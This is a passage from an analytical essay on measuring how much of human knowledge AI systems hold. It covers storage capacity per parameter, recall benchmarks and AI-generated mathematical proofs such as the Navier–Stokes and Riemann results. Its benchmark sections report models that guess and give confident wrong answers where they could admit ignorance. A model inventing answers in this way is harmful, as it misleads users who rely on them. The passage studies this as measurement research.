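An item belongs to A only if AI can reliably supply it, and the size of A can depend heavily on what "reliably" means. Suppose two systems each average 95 per cent when examiners put the same 100 questions to them many times. The first always gets the same 95 questions right, while the second answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time. If AI must supply an item correctly at least 99 per cent of the time for it to count, the first system covers 95 items and the second covers none, so an average score isn't enough to calculate A.

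Any coverage share needs an error rate alongside it, because the share doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. Treanor points out that people fall short of omniscience partly because some of their beliefs are wrong. In the worked example, an AI that admitted it didn't know the 25 people-only items would have the same coverage share as one that invented an answer to each, but the mill would be much safer with the first. People's answers have to meet the same standard, since a mechanic can misremember a type number.

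The result also depends on how people ask. When a model lists theorems, it mostly repeats the famous ones, so Li and colleagues estimated how many more would appear if they asked for 100 times as many. Their method uses the rare answers, because if many theorems have turned up only once or twice, many others probably haven't turned up yet. This correction can change how models rank. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 to 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 to 1,189).

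A fair test of coverage should ask for items as a user would, and most users come with a particular problem. A student who asked about a theorem by name might get a correct statement at once, even if an AI asked to list theorems would first produce it somewhere in the next 60 million answers. Someone who wanted a list could hardly rely on getting that theorem.

### One mechanic or all of humanity

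The worked example compared AI with all people together. Suppose instead that H contains only what one mechanic knows, which is six of the 100 items, and that AI also holds four of those. Together, AI and the mechanic hold 77 items. AI covers 97 per cent of that total, and its exclusive share rises from 15 to 92 per cent. The fact that an AI system knows far more than one person is therefore very weak evidence that it knows more than humanity.

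Comparing AI with everyone is difficult because people don't automatically pool what they know. Unless the warehouse worker and the driver talk, nobody can tell the mill that its part will arrive on Thursday. Whether that fact belongs to H depends on how much time and communication the test allows.

The same choice arises in defining A. If A covers all AI systems together, the shares would be the same whether one company controlled everything in it or a thousand groups each ran their own system. Downes worries about such a concentration of capability, and proposes developing more and different AI and keeping books and online text open to all. Those measures could spread control widely without changing AI's coverage share.

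If AI has to look up 20 of the 60 items it shares with people, losing retrieval cuts its coverage from 75 to 55 per cent and leaves its exclusive share at 15 per cent. If people instead lose their books, and they depend on them for 30 of the shared items, they can supply only 55 of the 100 items from memory, and AI's exclusive share rises to 45 per cent. A test that lets a model search the web while people answer from memory will therefore exaggerate what only AI knows.

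### Why copies add no items

Running more copies of a model adds thinking capacity, so people wait less for answers. It doesn't change either share, because every copy has the same set of knowledge, A, and combining a set with itself adds nothing (A∪A = A).

Counting copies can greatly inflate a measure of information. Hilbert and López estimate that the DNA in one adult holds around 10²² bytes, more than all the world's devices could store in 2007. They get this figure by multiplying about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters by 60 trillion cells. But the cells carry copies of the same genome, and one copy takes up about 750 megabytes at two bits per pair.

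Copies can start to differ once they are in use. One that helps a hospital and another that helps a mill may each record facts that the other lacks, and a copy that proves a new theorem can pass it to the rest. A then grows only by the number of distinct new items the copies learn, so a theorem that a million copies prove adds just one.

### Patents, research spending and stored bytes

Economists and information scientists have long measured things that resemble a stock of knowledge. Economists often count patents, which governments record in large public databases. But the count can change for reasons unrelated to invention. US patent grants fell in the 1970s, and *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) traced the fall to tight budgets at the Patent Office. Patents per dollar of research spending also fell over a longer period, but Griliches believed this was because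 the meaning of the figures had changed, not because research was yielding less. He still considered patents a unique resource for studying technical change. Three decades later, *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) found that their uses and limitations were still a core issue.

Many inventions are never patented. According to *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, manufacturers say they patent about half of their new products and a third of their new processes. When researchers searched for patents on inventions entered in prize competitions, they usually found them for only 10 to 30 per cent, although a Japanese study found them for nearly all the prize winners. Patents seem to be a better measure of invention in medicines. *Beyond Patents* attributes the growing use of patents in research to social scientists' bias towards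 large, easily quantified databases.

Patents are also a flawed measure of AI's share of knowledge because an inventor has to publish how an invention works to get one. A patent therefore gives someone the sole right to use an idea but lets everyone else learn it. Patent counts leave out a company's secret recipe, which is much closer to exclusive knowledge, and theorems, which nobody can patent.

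Another method adds up what companies and governments spend on research and development (R and D). Economists treat this spending as an investment, like money spent on a factory. Each year they take the previous year's total, subtract a percentage for knowledge that has lost its value, and add the new spending. If a company spends £10 million a year and 15 per cent of the total is subtracted annually, the total eventually settles at about £67 million, where the yearly loss equals the new spending. Economists use this total, called R and D capital, to study whether research makes companies more productive.

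But it measures what knowledge cost, so a failed project adds as much as a successful one that cost the same. It leaves out the operator's ear, because she trained it on the job and no research budget paid for it. It could also badly misjudge AI's contribution. If a model solved for £1,000 a problem that would have cost a laboratory £1 million, the discovery would add only a thousandth as much to the stock.

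Hilbert and López counted stored information directly. They used more than 1,100 sources to estimate the capacity of 60 kinds of technology, from books and vinyl records to hard disks, and found that the world's storage grew from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 in 2007 (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes). To make the years comparable, they converted everything to the size it would have with the best compression of 2007. Compression removes whatever a machine could reconstruct, such as the parts of a film frame that repeat the previous one, and it can shrink raw video to a sixtieth of its size.

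People did not know 119 times as much in 2007 as in 1986. The inventory measures capacity, not unique content, so a million discs of one film count a million times. It also leaves out human memory, which Hilbert and López justify by saying that people's capacity to remember has hardly changed over recent decades. That is reasonable for a study of how fast technology has grown, but not for a comparison between AI and people, because H would then exclude everything people know but have never written down, including much of what AI may be unable to supply.

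## Tests of what models store and recall

For AI to cover most written knowledge, models have to store it and recall it reliably when asked. Researchers usually test these abilities separately. They measure storage by training models on data containing a known amount of information, and recall by asking trained models questions.

### Two bits per parameter

Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring how much a model stores, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a page contains, and a model can often guess the next word from grammar alone. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by training models on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote these up in ordinary sentences. Recording which of 300 universities a person attended takes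 log₂ 300 bits, or about 8.2, and recording all five attributes takes about 47. Allen-Zhu and Li then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

Models of many sizes and several designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store nearly four million of these people. But each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training, and with 100 appearances the models stored half as much. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

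Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random sequences of tokens instead of facts in *How much do language models memorize?*. If each token comes from a list of 2,048, it takes 11 bits to specify one token and 704 to specify a sequence of 64. Suppose a trained model gives every correct next token a probability of one half. Someone who has the model then needs only one more bit per token, or 64 in all, to reconstruct the sequence. The other 640 bits must be in the parameters, because a random sequence has no patterns that would help the model guess. Morris and colleagues added up the bits stored this way across sequences and arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

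These figures depend on the set-up. The models in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities have at most 7 million parameters, while the largest models have more than a trillion. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters, and the result rose from 3.0 to almost 4 bits when training lasted 16 times as long. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models that had to memorise random labels stored only 0.78 bits.

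In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) taught small models up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest model that could learn them all. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it uses for each token. Doubling the number of facts added only about two to the width needed, and Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold substantially more than earlier work implied. However, each new name also needs its own list of numbers, which are parameters too, and with 49,920 facts these lists made up 99 per cent of all parameters. Counting every parameter, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger sets of facts, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

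More computation doesn't seem to raise this limit. Some models run the same layers several times before producing a token, which adds computation without adding parameters. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites experiments in which this improved reasoning but left capacity at about 2 bits per parameter.

Developers often store each parameter with fewer digits to make models cheaper to run, but this compression can reduce how much knowledge a model holds. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss at 8 bits of storage per parameter, but at 4 bits the knowledge stored fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily compressed small models still write rare words that they can no longer define, so a user might not notice the loss from the model's writing.

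### A trillion parameters, one memory and the public web

A model with a trillion parameters could store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. That is 2,000 to 3,600 times the capacity of one person's memory, which the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 at about a billion bits. His is the lowest published estimate, and the highest would give one person tens of millions of times the model's capacity. Landauer's figure is probably fairer because he based it on how much people remembered in experiments, not on the number of connections in a brain. But even on his estimate, the model could store only as much as the residents of a small town could remember if none of their memories overlapped.

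The model's capacity looks much smaller when compared with written text. If the world's public text comes to 300 trillion tokens, with four characters per token and Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, it contains 1,200 trillion bits. The model has room for between 0.17 and 0.3 per cent of them. If all those bits were useful knowledge, no model of this size could store more than a small fraction of it.

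Public text repeats itself. If it stated everything 600 times on average, its distinct content would come to 2 trillion bits, which a trillion parameters could hold. Many of the remaining bits encode wording. Two manuals can give the same bearing clearance in different sentences, and a model needs extra bits to reproduce both, although a mechanic learns nothing new from the second.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks total about 20.5 billion words. They believe that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store. At six characters per word and one bit per character, the same text would come to about 123 billion bits, nearly nine times as many. The 14 billion figure is a judgement, and counting finer details as knowledge would raise it. The figure of one bit per character also depends on what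 the reader already knows. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that a compression program starts with no prior knowledge and learns as it goes through a text, while a language model has learned beforehand.

The estimate may also overstate how many facts a model can store, because the model uses the same parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory left for unconnected facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests. If only a hundredth of the capacity were available, a trillion parameters would hold 20 to 36 billion bits of such facts. By Allen-Zhu and Li's count, that would still be enough for Wikipedia and the textbooks, but not for much of the rest of the record.

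Web pages repeat famous facts far more often than obscure ones, so repetition mainly helps models store the famous ones. Allen-Zhu and Li think that a single pass through a large collection of web pages might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. The manual for the mill's drying machine might appear once, far short of the 100 appearances that gave only half the full rate of storage. Training data could therefore average 600 repetitions per fact and still include a great many facts that appear only a few times.

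A system with retrieval doesn't need to store a manual that it can fetch. The limit on storage therefore applies only to what a model can answer unaided, and a system that can look things up can cover a much larger share of human knowledge.

### What the recall tests leave out

The best-known test of unaided recall is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions with brief answers, on subjects from science to television. OpenAI designed them to be hard for models at the time, and its own GPT-4o got fewer than half right. Some of the official answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

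*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions chosen to be closer to what many users want to know, all with answers in Wikipedia. The final set contains only the questions that were difficult for models.

This filtering helps to compare two good models, but it makes the score a bad estimate of coverage. Suppose models can already answer 900 of 1,000 questions that people ask, and an examiner removes those 900. If a new model answers 40 of the remaining 100, it scores 40 per cent on the test, although it could answer 94 per cent of the original questions.

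Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, which specialists wrote at the limits of their fields. The organisers dropped questions that existing models could answer. Developers often report results both with and without tools, such as web search and a calculator program, which indicates how much the tools help. Even the score without tools does not measure stored knowledge alone, because many of the questions take long reasoning, and a model might know every relevant fact and still get the answer wrong.

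Other choices make models look better than they are. Examiners need a source for each question and a way to mark the answer, so tests favour facts that are already on well-organised websites. Using a model to write the questions narrows the range of facts further. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) built a test with seven levels of obscurity and asked GPT-5 to write questions for it. About 82 per cent landed in the two easiest levels, however obscure he asked them to be, so he had to take most of the harder ones from databases.

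A model could therefore score high on such a test whether it knows most of what people need to know or only a little. None of these benchmarks uses a random sample of useful knowledge, and nobody has a list to sample from.

### When a wrong answer costs more than silence

Most tests give zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed its Omniscience index to discourage guessing. The index, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without tools and are told to respond only when confident.

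The index is 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0. The table gives launch results from November 2025, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | About 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | About −10 |
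| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | About −6 |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus but was wrong far more often. A model can therefore know more than another and still make more false statements, which an accuracy score alone would hide. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and scored zero, would have come fourth. Companies have since released newer models, so these results can't be used to judge the best current one.

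Deducting one mark for each wrong answer is somewhat arbitrary. Under this rule, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If ordering the wrong bearing costs a mill nine times as much as the right answer would save, the mill is better off with an answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. A student revising for a quiz can tolerate more guesses.

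Models can also lose marks by declining to answer. In Li's test, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5 per cent and the later Opus 4.8 only 61.9 per cent. Li attributes most of the fall to more frequent refusals, not to lost knowledge. A change that makes a model more trustworthy can therefore look like forgetting on this kind of test, even if it raises the model's score on a benchmark that penalises wrong answers.

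### Facts that a model stores but does not state

A model's wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from its parameters. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, store facts that they fail to state. They asked about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or which company made a given product, and collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model. Then they compared two ways of ranking the right answers against the wrong ones.

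The first ranking used only the model's output probabilities. For the second, Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier did better in all three models, by 40 per cent on average, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

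The classifier could not have learned the answers from its own training, because the roughly 2,000 marked questions it was trained on were about different facts. They could teach it what a correct answer tends to look like inside the model, but not who wrote a particular book. A more serious limitation is that recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and an examiner had to supply the right name before the classifier could pick it out. A mechanic who asks for a type number gets no benefit from a fact that the model stores but cannot produce, so such facts do not count towards AI's coverage until developers find a way to get them out.

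Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, extended the question to much larger models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave each model the passage leading up to the fact and asked for the missing name. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked about the fact in both directions, for example where Oasis played its first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered every version of the question correctly most of the time.

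By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered immediately. When they first wrote out intermediate steps, which developers call thinking, they still failed on 11 to 12 per cent. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that such models had stored but couldn't state directly. It recovered far fewer of those they had not stored, which suggests that it mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

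The order of the names in the original sentence also matters. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of stored facts when the question followed that order and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. With multiple-choice answers, however, models generally did equally well in both directions, so they could recognise names that they could not produce.

Showing a model the text that precedes a fact might also help it work out an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by picking facts that are hard to guess and by switching thinking off during the storage test. Their choice of Wikipedia affects the results more, because many websites copy it and many developers train on it. A fact from a trade newsletter would be a much harder test of storage.

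### Rare facts, smaller languages and paper

Even within Wikipedia, rare facts are harder for models to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the pages in their study. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 85 per cent of the popular ones but only 63 per cent of the rare ones.

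Li tested more obscure facts. Many of his questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author, and others ask when a bridge opened or a town was founded. The best model in his main comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 83 per cent overall. At the hardest level, the leading models scored only 22 to 28 per cent, and Li warns that some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. He used other models to set the levels, so these percentages describe performance on questions that earlier models had failed, not the share of all rare facts that a model knows.

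His results support the idea that storage is limited. Open models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning scores at a given size had risen quickly. Developers can train a small model to reason better, but it can't use reasoning to work out what year a particular bridge opened.

Li and Calderon and colleagues seem to disagree about whether storage or recall is now the main problem, but they probably tested different parts of the record. A fact from Wikipedia may appear in a large model's training data in hundreds of copies and rewordings, in which case the difficulty is recalling it. If an obscure researcher's name appears only a few times, as it may, the model has less stored to recall.

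What a model learns depends on how often people write a fact down, which can differ greatly from how important the fact is. Models recognised fewer than a quarter of the researchers in Li's sample who had common East Asian surnames, compared with 45 per cent of those with distinctive names, after he controlled for citations. Researchers whose names were attached to popular software did far better than their citations would predict. For well-known places and institutions, models got 73 per cent of the names right but only 47 per cent of the years, presumably because people often mention a famous bridge but rarely say when it opened.

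Models are therefore likely to miss more of the knowledge that people record mainly in smaller languages. If a language has little public text, a local fact may never come near 100 appearances, even if every speaker knows it. One of Li's comparisons suggests that coverage in many languages does little to make up for this. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject predicted fairly well whether models knew about it. In the 78 cases where he also had visits to the English page, those visits were a much better predictor, and the number of editions added nothing once visits were taken into account. However, Li asked his questions in English, and a model might recall some facts only in the language it learned them in. Testing this would require asking about the same local facts in English and the local language, with questions written by local people.

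Models have no access to material that exists only on paper. Suppose a mill keeps 50 years of repair records in a filing cabinet. Anyone in the office can read them, but no model has trained on them and no search will find them, so only people can supply what they contain. If the mill were willing to share the records, a clerk could make them available by scanning them over a few days.

The tests described here draw on Wikipedia, public databases and published documents, so a model could get full marks on all of them without knowing anything that exists only in paper records. For the same reason, the tests can't measure how much useful knowledge such records hold, or show whether most of it still matters. Old repair records, for example, might contain a few facts that save a machine among thousands that nobody will ever need.

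### Good absorption, less reliable recall

The tests support the claim that models absorb recorded knowledge for facts that people have repeated many times online, which make up a large part of the record. The largest models store nearly all the Wikipedia facts they have been tested on. The evidence on obscure facts goes against the claim, and models have had no chance to absorb what exists only on unscanned paper.

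Tests have not yet shown that models reliably recall even well-documented facts. Calderon and colleagues required only that most of a model's answers be right, which is too lenient for someone ordering a bearing. They also collected eight answers to each question, too few to show that a model is right 99 per cent of the time. Better training and more thinking may bring out much of what models already store. A larger model is less promising for a document that appears only once. In Li's test, ten times as many parameters added only about two percentage points at the hardest level, so a mill with such a manual would probably gain more by scanning it and making it searchable.

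## New results produced by AI systems

To hold knowledge that people lack, AI has to make discoveries, since perfect recall of published facts would give it only what people had already found out. The argument's third premise is that AI will make discoveries faster than people can learn them. Mathematics is probably the best field for testing this so far, because AI companies have published hundreds of claimed results in it since the summer of 2026, and a computer can check a proof written out in enough detail.

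### From old papers to open problems

In an early claim of new results from AI, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions had already been published, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which was useful to him.

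Four months later, First Proof gave AI systems ten research-level problems that specialists had already solved, and kept the answers encrypted at first. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts the company thought that at least five of its proofs were probably right, and accepted that one it had previously trusted was wrong. Because the number of problems was fixed, everyone could see how often the model failed, though the project added no new theorems. First Proof also showed how hard it is to judge originality. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent".

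By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing answers to questions that people had not settled. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents proofs found by an early version of its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff helped write up the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, but the company credited the arguments to the model. It said there had been no progress on the main result for each problem for at least a decade, and that each solution had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

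### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

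OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had found a flow that breaks down. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, getting thinner and faster without limit while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem allows such a force, although the result left open what happens without one.

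OpenAI's staff steered the work, which they began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set some groups of AI agents (running copies of the model that can execute code and exchange messages) to prove that fluids stay smooth, and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group, and passed these on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

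The model also built on earlier human work. According to Quanta Magazine, the belief that such a breakdown was possible grew out of research since 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence of one in simpler equations. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. At first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts had no influence.

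OpenAI published the proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks each step in the code and accepts it only if it follows from basic axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. If the code passes, the exact statement written in it is true, though the paper could still contain mistakes.

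Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use school algebra to show how Lean can accept a formal proof when the written proof is wrong. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. ChatGPT wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the error in the written proof remained.

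They also found mismatches between the paper and the code in OpenAI's proof. At one step the paper bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives, while the code uses five, which gives a weaker bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem looks fairly safe, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* ("Formula and code do not match") reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the problem.

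Reading the whole paper takes even longer. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified its 166 pages (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried".

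### 722 manuscripts on 372 problems

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Stenseke gave the total as 719 a week later, presumably excluding these three. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements and hypotheses.

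That makes 17 manuscripts with known problems, or 2.4 per cent, within days. The real proportion is probably higher, because nobody had fully checked about half of the results before OpenAI published them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

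Some of the claims would be major achievements for any mathematician. One manuscript offers a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Another is about the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these points all lie on a line where one coordinate is exactly ½. The manuscript claims that this coordinate never exceeds ⅞. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. (The Fields Medal is among the highest honours in mathematics.)

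OpenAI released the papers without first putting them through journal peer review. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". His complaint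 was about the writing, so the proof may still be correct, but specialists can't learn much from a paper they can't follow.

It is also unclear how selective the release was. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The model's success rate can't be calculated by dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000, because one group may answer several problems and OpenAI may have left out minor successes. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would show mathematicians what kinds of problem are still beyond it.

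Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or ran so strongly against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI could keep producing theorems even when people have no more problems to give it, although many of the theorems might not interest anyone.

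### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in, in all dimensions. It also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast a computer can solve certain problems. The third claim was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is one part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The company gave its 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript to five physicists, who kept it private for about a month.

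After the Lean code was released, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence. He quotes the official description of the prize problem, which rules out this form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Woit is a harsh critic and calls some of the company's related claims fraudulent, but this objection rests on published wording that anyone can look up. Lean can confirm a theorem, but people have to decide whether that theorem solves the prize problem.

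For the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem proved does match the question asked. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the full hypothesis, and he released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics checked the code within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland found the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

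Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand the proof. He chose the approach, but he said Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he warned in a footnote that his summary of the proof's parts "might make zero sense". James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, but he also said that mathematicians had "really wanted to know why it was true", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Clay has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules normally require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

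On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released, so other mathematicians couldn't fully check the paper.

### Are people falling behind?

Whether people can keep up depends on what counts as learning. If knowing the bare fact is enough, the most famous AI-assisted discovery so far was known only to AI for almost no time. People learned within about a day of the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Many published theorems assume it, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. The code is public, so people could check the result again even if every AI model disappeared.

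Learning how the proof works will take much longer. Alpöge says that his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to read them all. The number theorist Frank Calegari concluded that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Philosophers can argue about whether having a proof without understanding it counts as knowledge.

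The delay is probably shorter than the page count suggests, though. Alpöge has said that the code "is full of garbage" and that he expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November. If the main idea fits into 200 pages, a good number theorist could learn it in a few months.

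Reading the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release would take 1,444 months of work if each needed two specialists for a month (an invented figure, and perhaps a low one). That is about six weeks each for 1,000 mathematicians, who could manage it once. If a company published as much every month, more than 1,400 mathematicians would have to do nothing but read. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Buying more of those hours would be much easier than training more specialists, especially as each paper needs readers who know its particular field.

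AI can also speed up the learning. Woit notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into documents people could read. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results. These efforts may help a lot, but AI-written explanations can contain the same kind of mistranslation that Bastounis and colleagues found, so somebody has to check them too.

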